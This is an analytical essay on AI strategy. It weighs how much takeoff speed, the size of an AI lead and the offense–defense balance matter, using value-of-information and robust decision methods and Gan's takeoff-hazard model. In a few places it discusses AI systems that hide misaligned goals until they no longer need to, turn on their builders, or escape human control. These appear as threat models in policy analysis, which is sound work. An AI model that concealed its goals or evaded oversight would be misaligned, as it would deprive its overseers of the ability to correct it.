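# Takeoff speed, AI lead size or offense–defense balance: which uncertainty matters most to AI strategy

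## What are the three uncertainties, and which strategies depend on them?

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and funders should act as AI systems approach, and perhaps pass, the abilities of the best human experts. Most people in the field want the benefits of the technology without a war, a catastrophe or a permanent concentration of power, but some recommend going faster and others recommend stopping. Much of this disagreement comes from different predictions about three things nobody yet knows: how fast AI will improve once it automates its own research, how far ahead the leader is, and whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

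### The three unknowns

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding the best human experts, measured in months or years. Progress is expected to speed up sharply once AI automates this research, because AI systems that can design and run experiments help build better systems, which then do the next round of research faster. A shortage of chips, among other things, would slow this feedback loop. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a fast takeoff in which the world goes from ordinary politics to control by a superintelligence, an AI far above human ability, in a year or two. Alexander thinks even a nimble government would struggle to respond in that time. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for several elections and a treaty.

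Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with timelines, which concern when the process starts, partly because some writers use "takeoff" for the starting moment itself. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. Someone could accept that date and still expect superintelligence in the spring of 2029, or not before 2038.

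The lead is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. If an American laboratory reaches some level of ability in January and a Chinese laboratory reaches it in September, the lead is eight months. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. It can differ from the lead because of spillover, the knowledge that passes from leader to follower through publications, staff, stolen secrets and the study of released products. Kokotajlo holds that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, a follower eight months behind might need well over eight months to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

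It also matters whose lead is meant. When President Trump says that the United States is "leading by a lot", he is comparing countries. When the media scholar Dave Karpf, who doubts that any company should set the pace, writes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race, he is comparing it with OpenAI, another American company (Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI and the United States a year ahead of China. If Anthropic alone paused for six months, it would lose first place, but the national lead would barely shrink. If Washington imposed the same pause on every American company, their order would stay the same and the United States would still lead China. A company that wants to slow down therefore has good reason to ask for a law that makes its American rivals slow down too.

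The offense–defense balance is how hard it is to do damage with a technology compared with preventing that damage. It has no agreed unit, but a ratio of costs comes closest. If an attacker can do a certain amount of harm for one million dollars and society must spend a hundred million to prevent it, offense has a hundred-to-one advantage. The balance differs from field to field. An AI system that finds software flaws is equally useful to intruders and maintainers, so the outcome depends on who finds a flaw first and how soon users install the fix. A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to distribute vaccines and install filters building by building. Kokotajlo thinks misuse by weak actors, such as small groups, is mostly manageable, except for bioweapons, where he thinks offense may beat defense.

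### Racing, and the argument from the lead

Racing means developing as fast as possible in order to reach very powerful AI first. The best case for it rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a position strong enough for one actor to overcome all rivals. If the first country to build superintelligence gains that advantage, the others lose permanently, and a more trustworthy country that holds back only lets a less trustworthy one win. Even some who want to slow down accept part of this argument. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

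Trump is the most powerful advocate of racing. On September 29, 2026, he promised never to "stifle" AI and described competition with China as a contest with a winner, a loser and no second place (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). He also gave the American lead as his reason for limiting cooperation with Beijing, saying "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

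Kokotajlo starts from the same lead but gives the opposite advice. In an interview passage that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he compares an AI agreement to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, where a leading power restrained itself to get a deal. His advice differs from Trump's because of how dangerous he believes AI is to its owner. A country's own warheads are very unlikely to turn on it, but Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on the people who built them under current conditions. Whether a large lead is a reason to press on or slow down therefore depends on whether the technology is safe for the country that has it.

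### Halting, and AI 2040: Plan A

Halting means stopping frontier development or strictly pacing it, alone or by agreement. Its advocates want time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Kokotajlo argues that trial and error will not work, because a capable system that ended up with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide them until it no longer needed to. He thinks developers would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps restart training with a different design. He considers three months nowhere near enough, and suspects that a decade would be too short if humans did all the research.

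The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story, which the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal relies on controlling chips, which inspectors can count. The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips. They also trace about 98.5% of existing chips, by the group's estimate, using sales records and the fact that large data centers are easy to see. The chips then go to licensed sites that the other side may audit, with monitoring equipment that would need another year or two of development. From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same time and rate. In the middle of that decade,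 they pause at roughly the level of the top human experts and put vast numbers of those systems to work on alignment under heavy guard.

The plan has three principles besides pacing. Developers would have to publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices. Companies in several countries would be allowed to catch up with the frontier. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing capacity they had built since signing it, so that nobody restarts the race with ten or a hundred times as many chips. To make that possible without a war, the United States would put new data centers in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada.

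The plan has a deadline because the group behind it does not expect the deal to last. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, points to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years, and to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, which expired in 2026. The group calculates that a secret project using the untraced 1.5% of chips would eventually become decisive, though it would need more than a decade. Better algorithms would also, in time, let people train dangerous systems with too little hardware for inspectors to find.

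Plan A's authors think it is unlikely to happen. The summary published with the 80,000 Hours interview puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites a range of 3–15% from individual authors, along with their estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. On the most hopeful of these figures, the chance that both countries sign such a deal and keep it working for a decade is about one in ten.

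Friedman's main objection to Plan A concerns the American lead. To make the deal attractive to Beijing, the plan gives Chinese firms access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would be least willing to concede. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment with inspections added. This conflict is the plan's weakest point, and better monitoring equipment does not resolve it.

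Other critics find Plan A too mild. Commenting online on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed dismantling the entire chip supply chain, including factories and machine tools, so that if a deal broke down, everyone would still be 10 to 20 years from a new race. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden stock of chips would matter far more once the rest were gone.

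### Diffusing and defending

Diffusing means deliberately spreading AI capability widely, for example by releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with suitable hardware run it. Its advocates fear that if one to three companies could do nearly all the world's work and chose their systems' values in secret, elections and laws might offer little protection against them. Kokotajlo makes broad access one of Plan A's principles for this reason. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank CFG, credits open-weight models with encouraging innovation and preventing concentrated power, but adds that they require robust defenses against misuse. Diffusing therefore depends on the offense–defense balance more than any other strategy does, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

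A defensive strategy focuses on protection against AI-enabled harm, such as secure software and biological defenses, whoever leads. CFG's version is a program of resilience across cybersecurity, the economy, information and public institutions. The strategy is attractive because it requires neither a rival's consent nor a correct guess about who is ahead. But its value depends on whether protection is affordable and can be put in place before the attacks come. Secure software would also offer little protection against a superintelligence that had escaped its developers' control.

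### Who chooses, and from what

A leading company decides what to train and when to release it. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay at his company (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

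The United States, the leading government, can bind all of its companies at once, but by December 2026 it had chosen not to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 29, which commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police, and Amodei called it only "a start".

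Amodei's own proposals go further. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories with access like an employee's, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If such a limit required a three-month wait before each much stronger model could help build the next, a takeoff that ran through four such models would last a year longer. Governments can therefore partly choose takeoff speed.

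Binding rules would need legislation or regulation, and the White House accord leaves room for both. Its text allows that it may make sense, over time, to "codify these steps into laws and regulations", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. But such a law could come too late. If its main measures took 18 months to start and the takeoff lasted a year, a law passed when the takeoff began would have its main measures start six months after the takeoff ended.

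A government that is behind in AI, above all China's, can race, stay close behind at lower cost, or hold back. Its choice will depend partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be, according to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which notes that American export controls can make catching up harder or easier. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, a small step that doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

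Funders cannot set the pace of AI development, but they can prepare options for those who do. Alexander has recommended grants to organizations developing the monitoring technology that Plan A needs. The same money could instead fund vaccines, software security or better forecasts.

These actors can combine strategies. Plan A combines a halt with diffusion, and the White House accord adds audits to a race. In practice, most of them are choosing where to put the next month of engineers' time, the next billion dollars of chips or the next concession in a negotiation. Kokotajlo's interim suggestions include an allocation rule of this kind, which would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development.

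Research into these uncertainties competes with the strategies themselves for people and money, and it is useful only if the answer arrives early enough to direct the next person or dollar to a better use. If a decision-maker could learn only one of the three in time, should it be takeoff speed, the size of the lead or the offense–defense balance?

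## How do you tell which uncertainty matters most to a choice?

In *A Value for Information*, a paper from the CIA's archives, Oldham asked a similar question: would the United States gain more from knowing the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles, or the exact number of Soviet interceptors meant to shoot down American missiles? The answer affected which intelligence systems to buy. Decision theorists handle such questions by calculating the value of information, which is how much better they expect a decision to turn out if someone learns a fact before making it.

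Learning a fact helps someone make a choice only if it might change what they choose. If a government would race whether takeoff was fast or slow, finding out which it will be doesn't help it decide whether to race.

The theory dates from around 1960. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* recounts that Robert Schlaifer measured the value of information in expected money, he and Howard Raiffa extended the measure to people who dislike risk, and Ronald Howard defined it as the most that someone should pay for an answer. Howard's 1966 example was a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Suppose its costs could be anything from zero to $1 million and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $2 million, with every figure in each range equally likely. The company's best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning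 its own costs before bidding would add only about $10,000. Learning the rival's bid would double the expected profit, because the company could bid just below it whenever it expected to make money at that price. Knowing the rival's bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs, although its range is only twice as wide.

### The formulas

Let a stand for a strategy, θ for everything unknown, and V(a, θ) for how well the strategy turns out when the truth is θ. E means the average over all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and maxₐ means the value of the best strategy. The expected value of perfect information is what a decision-maker gains by learning everything:

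EVPI = E[maxₐ V(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[V(a, θ)]

The term before the minus sign is the result, averaged over the possible truths, of learning the truth and then picking the best strategy for it. The term after the minus sign is the average result of picking one strategy now, before learning the truth.

Nobody can learn everything, so it is more useful to know the value of perfect information on a single variable, φ, such as takeoff speed:

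EVPPI(φ) = E[maxₐ E(V(a, θ) | φ)] − maxₐ E[V(a, θ)]

Here the decision-maker learns φ and picks the strategy with the best average payoff over whatever is still unknown. The calculation then averages that payoff over the possible values of φ.

Real studies and forecasts are fallible. The value of one that produces a result y has the same form:

EVSI(y) = E[maxₐ E(V(a, θ) | y)] − maxₐ E[V(a, θ)]

You can calculate the expected payoff of choosing a strategy after a study by listing the results the study might produce, updating the probabilities for each result, finding the best strategy in each case, and averaging the payoffs of those strategies, weighted by how likely each result is.

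In *Value of Information*, Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) credit the underlying concepts to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book and use them to find which new survey data would most improve estimates of HIV prevalence among men who have sex with men in London. They explain that EVPI is the most that could be gained from any research, and EVPPI is the most that could be gained from a study that bears only on φ. A study is worth doing if its own value exceeds its cost.

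None of these values can be negative if nobody else reacts to what the decision-maker learns, because she can always ignore it. In a race between countries, a country can end up worse off for making a discovery if its rival hears of it and speeds up.

### A worked example

Suppose a government must choose between racing and pausing. It estimates a 30% chance of a fast takeoff and scores how well each strategy would turn out. The numbers are invented.

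| Strategy | Fast takeoff (30%) | Slow takeoff (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 70 | 50 | 56 |
| Racing | 20 | 65 | 51.5 |

Without further information, the government should pause, which scores 56 on average. If it could learn the takeoff speed first, it would pause in a fast takeoff and score 70, or race in a slow one and score 65. The average would then be 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 65 = 66.5, so the information is worth 66.5 − 56 = 10.5. All of that gain comes from the 70% chance of a slow takeoff, where the government scores 15 points more by racing instead of pausing. In a fast takeoff, it would have paused anyway.

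Learning whether takeoff will be fast is worth most when the options are nearly tied. Pausing and racing are equally good when the chance of a fast takeoff is about 23%, and near that point the information is worth about 11.5. If the government were already 90% sure of a fast takeoff, the information would be worth only 1.5, because it would almost always confirm the existing plan.

A forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether takeoff is fast or slow, is worth about half as much as certainty. A forecast of slow takeoff would cut the chance of a fast one from 30% to about 10%, and the government would race. A forecast of fast takeoff would raise the chance to 63%, and the government would pause. The expected score would be 61.4, a gain of 5.4. A forecast that is right 60% of the time would add only 0.3. Below about 59% accuracy, a forecast would add nothing, even if it contained real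 evidence. The chance of fast takeoff would stay above 23% even after a forecast of slow takeoff, so the government would pause either way.

### Important unknowns that are not worth studying

Suppose there is also an even chance of a global financial crisis, unrelated to takeoff speed, that would lower the score of both strategies by 30. The expected value of pausing falls to 41 and that of racing to 36.5, so pausing is still ahead by 4.5 points. Learning whether the crisis will happen has no value for this choice, because the government would pause either way.

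Yet the crisis affects the outcome more than takeoff speed does. If the government pauses, a crisis lowers its score by 30 points, while a slow takeoff lowers it by 20 compared with a fast one. A forecaster who only wanted to predict the score should study the crisis first, because it accounts for almost three-quarters of the variance. Jackson and colleagues treat prediction as a decision problem in which the value of information can be the expected reduction in variance. The forecaster and the government rank the uncertainties differently because the forecaster cares about the score itself, while the government cares about the difference in score between its options.

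One-way sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst varies one input at a time to see how the result changes, can mislead for the same reason. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* notes that this analysis answers a slightly different question. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) prefers the value of information because it measures a variable's importance in terms of "the overall prescription for action". The Forecasting Research Institute compares forecasting questions by how far an answer would shift people's beliefs, but such a measure can also give a high score to an answer that would change no decision.

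The value of resolving an uncertainty can depend on which options are available. If the government could also set up an emergency fund that would help only in a crisis, it would have reason to find out whether one was coming. An analysis that leaves out such options can therefore understate the value of research.

### Unknowns that are worth studying only together

Suppose, in a separate example, that racing succeeds only if the leader has a long lead and takeoff is fast. If both hold, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage before rivals can catch up, and racing is worth 80. Otherwise, rivals catch up and racing is worth 10. A safer fallback strategy is always worth 50. The lead is equally likely to be long or short, and takeoff is, independently, equally likely to be fast or slow.

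Racing has an expected value of 27.5, so the government takes the fallback, which is worth 50. If it learns that the lead is long, the expected value of racing rises to 45, the average of 80 and 10, which is still below 50. If it learns that the lead is short, the value of racing falls to 10. The government takes the fallback either way, so learning the lead size alone is worth 0. The same arithmetic gives 0 for learning the takeoff speed alone. Learning both is worth 7.5, because in one case out of four the government discovers that the conditions for racing hold and gains 30 points by switching.

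An analyst who tested the unknowns one at a time would wrongly advise against studying either. If each study cost 4 points, commissioning both at once would also be a mistake, because the pair would cost 8 points and gain only 7.5. The government should study the lead first and pay for the takeoff study only if the lead turns out to be long, since the takeoff study is worth 15 points in that case but nothing before the lead is known. This approach costs 6 points on average and still gains 7.5.

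If two unknowns are strongly correlated, learning one reveals most of the other, so studying the second adds little. A ranking that treats each unknown separately is therefore only a starting point for deciding what to study.

### Why two people can rank the same unknowns differently

The value of information depends on the scores in these examples, which are judgments about what is good and bad. The government above gave racing in a fast takeoff a score of 20. A rival party that thinks the country would control whatever it built might score the same outcome at 60. That party would race, and it would put the value of learning the takeoff speed at 3 instead of 10.5. If it raised the score above 70, racing would be the best choice in every case and the information would have no value. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is to its owner will therefore disagree about which research to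 fund, even if they agree on every probability.

Attitudes to risk can also reverse a ranking of uncertainties. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes someone who can decline to bet or take one of two gambles. The small gamble has a 40% chance of winning $1,000 and otherwise loses $1,000. The large one has a 30% chance of winning $3,000 and otherwise loses $3,000. Someone who can learn the result before betting will never lose, so only the wins count. Someone with a high tolerance for risk would rather learn the result of the large gamble, but a very cautious person would choose the small one, because a better chance of winning something matters more to her than the size of the prize. A company with many investors and a government afraid of one irreversible disaster could likewise disagree about which unknown to study, even with the same evidence.

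### The objection from deep uncertainty

These calculations require probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones for very powerful AI. There are no past takeoffs to check forecasts against, whereas meteorologists can check how often it rained after they forecast rain.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, calls this deep uncertainty. It arises when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. AI strategy has all of these problems. The study questions whether asking experts for their probabilities helps, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. It also predicts that people with something at stake will choose whichever probabilities support the policy they already want. In the worked example,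 a lobbyist could make the case for racing just by arguing the chance of a fast takeoff down from 30% to 20%.

Forecasts can also fail because they leave something out. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Channel Tunnel. Most studies of future traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and the chance that ferry operators would cut their prices. Twenty years after the tunnel opened, it still carried fewer passengers than predicted. Calculating the value of information would not have revealed these omissions, because the calculation covers only the unknowns that someone has put into the model. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) calls the quest for predictions "counterproductive and sometimes dangerous" for problems such as climate change.

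Defenders of probabilities reasonably reply that if experts refuse to assign them, people who know less will supply their own. Marchau and colleagues report this argument from the dispute over climate scenarios. A government's choice also implies a probability, even if the government never states one. If it accepts the scores in the worked example and races, it is acting as if the chance of a fast takeoff were below 23%.

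A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* also argues, in reply, that deep uncertainty makes the value of information more relevant. Suppose a researcher gives even odds that a project will do enormous good or half as much harm, but admits that the odds reflect pure ignorance and could easily shift with more analysis. The commenter would want that analysis before going ahead. On this view, a shaky probability is still usable, and being shaky is a reason to gather more information.

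These replies show that you can't avoid assigning some probability, but they don't make that probability accurate. When the inputs are guesses, a score of 10.5 for one unknown and 9 for another doesn't show that the first matters more. A gap between 10.5 and 0 can be very informative, because the zero may stay zero whatever probability you assign, as it did for the financial crisis.

### Choosing without probabilities

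Minimax regret, a rule from the statistician L. J. Savage, does without probabilities. The regret of a strategy a in a future f is how far it falls short of the best strategy for that future:

Regret(a, f) = (value of the best strategy in f) − V(a, f)

The rule is to choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. In the worked example, pausing has a regret of 0 if takeoff is fast and 15 if it is slow, while racing has a regret of 50 if takeoff is fast and 0 if it is slow. The largest regret is 15 for pausing and 50 for racing, so the government should pause. The financial crisis doesn't affect this choice either, because it lowers the payoffs of the best strategy and the chosen one equally.

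Savage knew the rule had serious flaws, which Lempert and colleagues list. It can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. If we add a one-in-a-million future in which pausing scores 60 points less than racing, the largest regret of pausing becomes 60, so under the rule the government must race. When a group uses the rule, a view held by one person counts as much as a view held by a thousand, and members can get their way by lying about how much weight they give to a future.

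Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed, also uses regret but looks for a strategy that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures. Analysts simulate a large set of futures, propose a strategy, and have a computer search for futures in which it fails. Then they revise the strategy and search again.

Their test case was economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. No strategy fixed in advance did well in every case. The best candidate, Safety Valve, set near-term pollution goals but relaxed them if meeting them cost more than 1% of GDP. It did badly in 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. The team then calculated how likely those 51 would have to be before policymakers should prefer the best alternative. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as any other future, giving the 51 a combined probability of almost a fifth. When the team allowed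 for unexpected leaps in technology, the threshold fell to five times as likely.

Analysts return to probabilities at the end of this process, using them as a threshold that people can debate. Lempert and colleagues describe the approach as consistent with standard probability theory but the reverse of the usual practice, in which analysts ask experts how likely everything is and then compute the best strategy. Here, analysts first find the few futures in which a good strategy would fail, then ask whether those futures are likely enough to worry about.

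Some writers want to apply this to AI. A LessWrong post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments should favor preparations that are useful in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones, and revise their plans when conditions reach agreed thresholds. But a fast takeoff might leave too little time for such revisions. Racing and halting are also hard to combine into one strategy that does tolerably well in every scenario.

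### What survives of the ranking

People using robust decision making still have to decide which unknowns matter most, because they have to choose signposts. An unknown makes a good signpost if it separates the futures in which a strategy works from those in which it fails. In the environmental study, a sensitivity analysis found that Safety Valve's failures depended most on how much pollution poorer countries could sustain and how much their future leaders would care about the environment. Anyone who adopted that strategy would have reason to watch those two things first.

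The equivalent for AI is to find the value of each unknown at which the choice changes, then check whether reasonable estimates fall on both sides. In the worked example, the government only has to decide whether the chance of a fast takeoff is above or below 23%, not defend its exact estimate of 30%. If every serious estimate were between 40% and 80%, the disagreement would not affect policy.

Regret also limits how much research can be worth. The value of perfect information equals the average regret of the best choice available today. Pausing has a regret of 15 in 70% of cases, which gave the earlier value of 10.5. An average cannot exceed the largest case, so learning the takeoff speed cannot be worth more than 15 in this example, whatever the probabilities. Trying every probability from 0 to 100% lowers that limit to about 11.5. It also shows that the information is worth at least 5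 to anyone whose estimate is between 10% and 66%.

People who disagree about strategy may therefore still agree on which questions to research. Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 15% should race, and someone who puts it at 60% should pause. Learning whether takeoff will be fast is worth 7.5 to the first person and 6 to the second, so they could share the cost of a study even though they disagree about whether to race or pause.

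## How would learning the takeoff speed change the choice?

A government that knew takeoff would last nine months could drop plans to ratify a treaty or build vaccine factories after takeoff began, because there wouldn't be time. It is harder to say whether that government should also want something different, such as racing instead of halting.

### What a year and a decade allow

Racing has the greatest potential benefit if takeoff is fast. If takeoff lasts six months, a leader that is six months ahead could have systems far beyond the best human experts by the time its rival automates AI research. If takeoff lasts ten years, the same lead would cover only a twentieth of that period, and rivals would have years to copy the leader, form alliances or rearm. But a fast takeoff also makes racing more dangerous, because the leader has little time to find out whether its own systems are safe.

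A faster takeoff makes a halt both more valuable and harder to arrange. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped alone, so domestic pacing could gain about that much time. An international agreement could provide years or even decades, but would take longer to set up. One extra year more than doubles the time for safety research in a nine-month takeoff, but adds only a tenth in a ten-year one.

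Diffusion depends on millions of people learning to use a technology, changing how they work and buying equipment. In a takeoff of a few months, most hospitals and small businesses would still be deciding whether to adopt a model that was already obsolete, while a few skilled attackers could use it immediately. A defensive strategy also takes time, because protections have to be put in place however quickly AI designs them. A funder who expected a fast takeoff would have to pay for defenses now.

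Forethought, a research organization, compares several such paths in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). If AI changes little until a sudden jump to superintelligence, the paper recommends preparing to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. Most other problems could be left until superintelligent systems can help. If AI transforms the economy first, different people may hold power by the time the most capable systems arrive, and legal frameworks for AI agents become more useful. Forethought thinks knowing which changes come first would guide action at least as much as knowing when they start. It also suspects people pay too much attention to the sudden path because it is easier to picture.

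A slow takeoff has its own dangers. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the world more stable, because much of the danger comes from a long period in which nobody is sure what the technology can do and states may miscalculate. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that companies are already cutting corners because they are moving so fast. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, predicts that a slow takeoff would bring massive economic and social upheaval before AI surpasses humans, but still considers it more likely to end well than a fast one.

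### Gan's takeoff model

These arguments don't show how much a given delay would improve safety. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that does show this, under explicit assumptions. He introduced it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and applied it to competing AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A third paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), extends it to agreements between countries.

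Takeoff in the model starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI surpasses the top human experts in virtually every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 in between. A lab divides its compute, meaning its chips and the data centers that run them, among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Its total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the lab does. If a share x goes to capability research, then

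pace of progress = φ(F) × √(xK)

Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by models of capability F. Gan assumes it rises tenfold over the takeoff. Most predictions of rapid progress rely on this feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that improves them.

The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. State hazard, h, is the monthly danger of having a system of a given capability in use. Step hazard, k, is the danger added by each advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan compares them to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain and the danger of each stretch climbed. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

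monthly hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research at the usual effort adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to risk from the systems it already has. Delay helps only if the added knowledge reduces risk by more than the added exposure increases it. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add exposure, and in Gan's model nobody would have a reason to slow down.

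Most of the inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured any of the hazards. Gan took several inputs from numbers that the AI Futures Project gave "for the sake of example": three leading companies, a takeoff of 18 months at full speed, a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, and a 40% chance under strict regulation. He assumed that full speed means putting half of all compute into capability research and 5% into safety. He also assumed that state and step hazard contribute equally, and that three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range.

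### Three racing labs and a common rule

In the lab-race paper, three labs compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

In Gan's model, racing labs put 50% of their compute into research, complete the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the same share for every lab, chosen to maximize the labs' own combined payoff, would cut research to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. The 69 months is a result of the model, but the 18 months is an input, because Gan adjusted the contest sensitivity (how much a head start improves a lab's odds) until the labs chose the 50% share that he had defined as full speed.

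Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which offsets a month of discounting at 3% a year. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083. Its threshold is higher by 0.005 because it counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and by another 0.075 because delay helps its rivals win the prize.

Under the common rule, research would nearly stop, then slowly restart with far more chips. The research share is only 0.06%, but compute would grow almost 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, that share would provide more than three times the research compute that a full-speed lab uses at the start. The rule also depends on chip production doubling every six months for almost six years, which is a bold assumption.

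Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less. If a single lab slows to 0.06%, its rivals drop only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A pledge by all three would not last without enforcement, since each would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord doesn't slow the race in the model because it doesn't limit research shares. Its audits might push labs to do more safety research, but labs race harder when they feel safer. When Gan raised the safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs put all the rest of their compute into capability research, and the risk fell only to 54%.

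In the model, open publication slows the labs to the coordinated pace without anyone setting it, with the same 0.06% average research share. Every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier and none can win the prize by moving faster. Each lab's research also advances the others and adds to a danger they all share, so no lab can gain time for itself while leaving most of the danger to others.

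This is a surprising argument for diffusing, which people usually associate with faster progress. But it works only if labs publish everything immediately. If they publish late or keep some research private, they have a reason to speed up again. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. The AI Futures Project wants such openness under Plan A but is warier of the United States publishing alone. It adds that the case for publishing alone depends partly on whether Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway.

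### How much the length of takeoff changes

Gan reran the model for full-speed takeoffs of 9 to 36 months. He kept the contest sensitivity fixed because customers might reward a head start in the same way however long takeoff lasts. "Full-speed takeoff" in the table is how long takeoff would last if labs put half their compute into research.

| Full-speed takeoff | Research share when racing | Takeoff when racing | Risk when racing | Research share under a common rule | Takeoff under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
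|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 0.02% | 63 months | 10% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9 months | 79% | 0.03% | 65 months | 8% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 0.09% | 74 months | 5% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 0.15% | 84 months | 4% |

In the model, racing labs put 95% of their compute into research, the maximum allowed, when takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months, but only 33% when it lasts 36 months. A short takeoff spreads the same hazard over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more. At a 50% research share in a nine-month takeoff, another month of delay removes 0.110 of cumulative hazard through better safety knowledge but adds 0.064 through longer exposure. The net reduction of 0.046 is well short of the 0.083 a racing lab requires to accept the delay, so the labs speed up.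 Learning that takeoff will be fast could therefore lead labs to make it faster.

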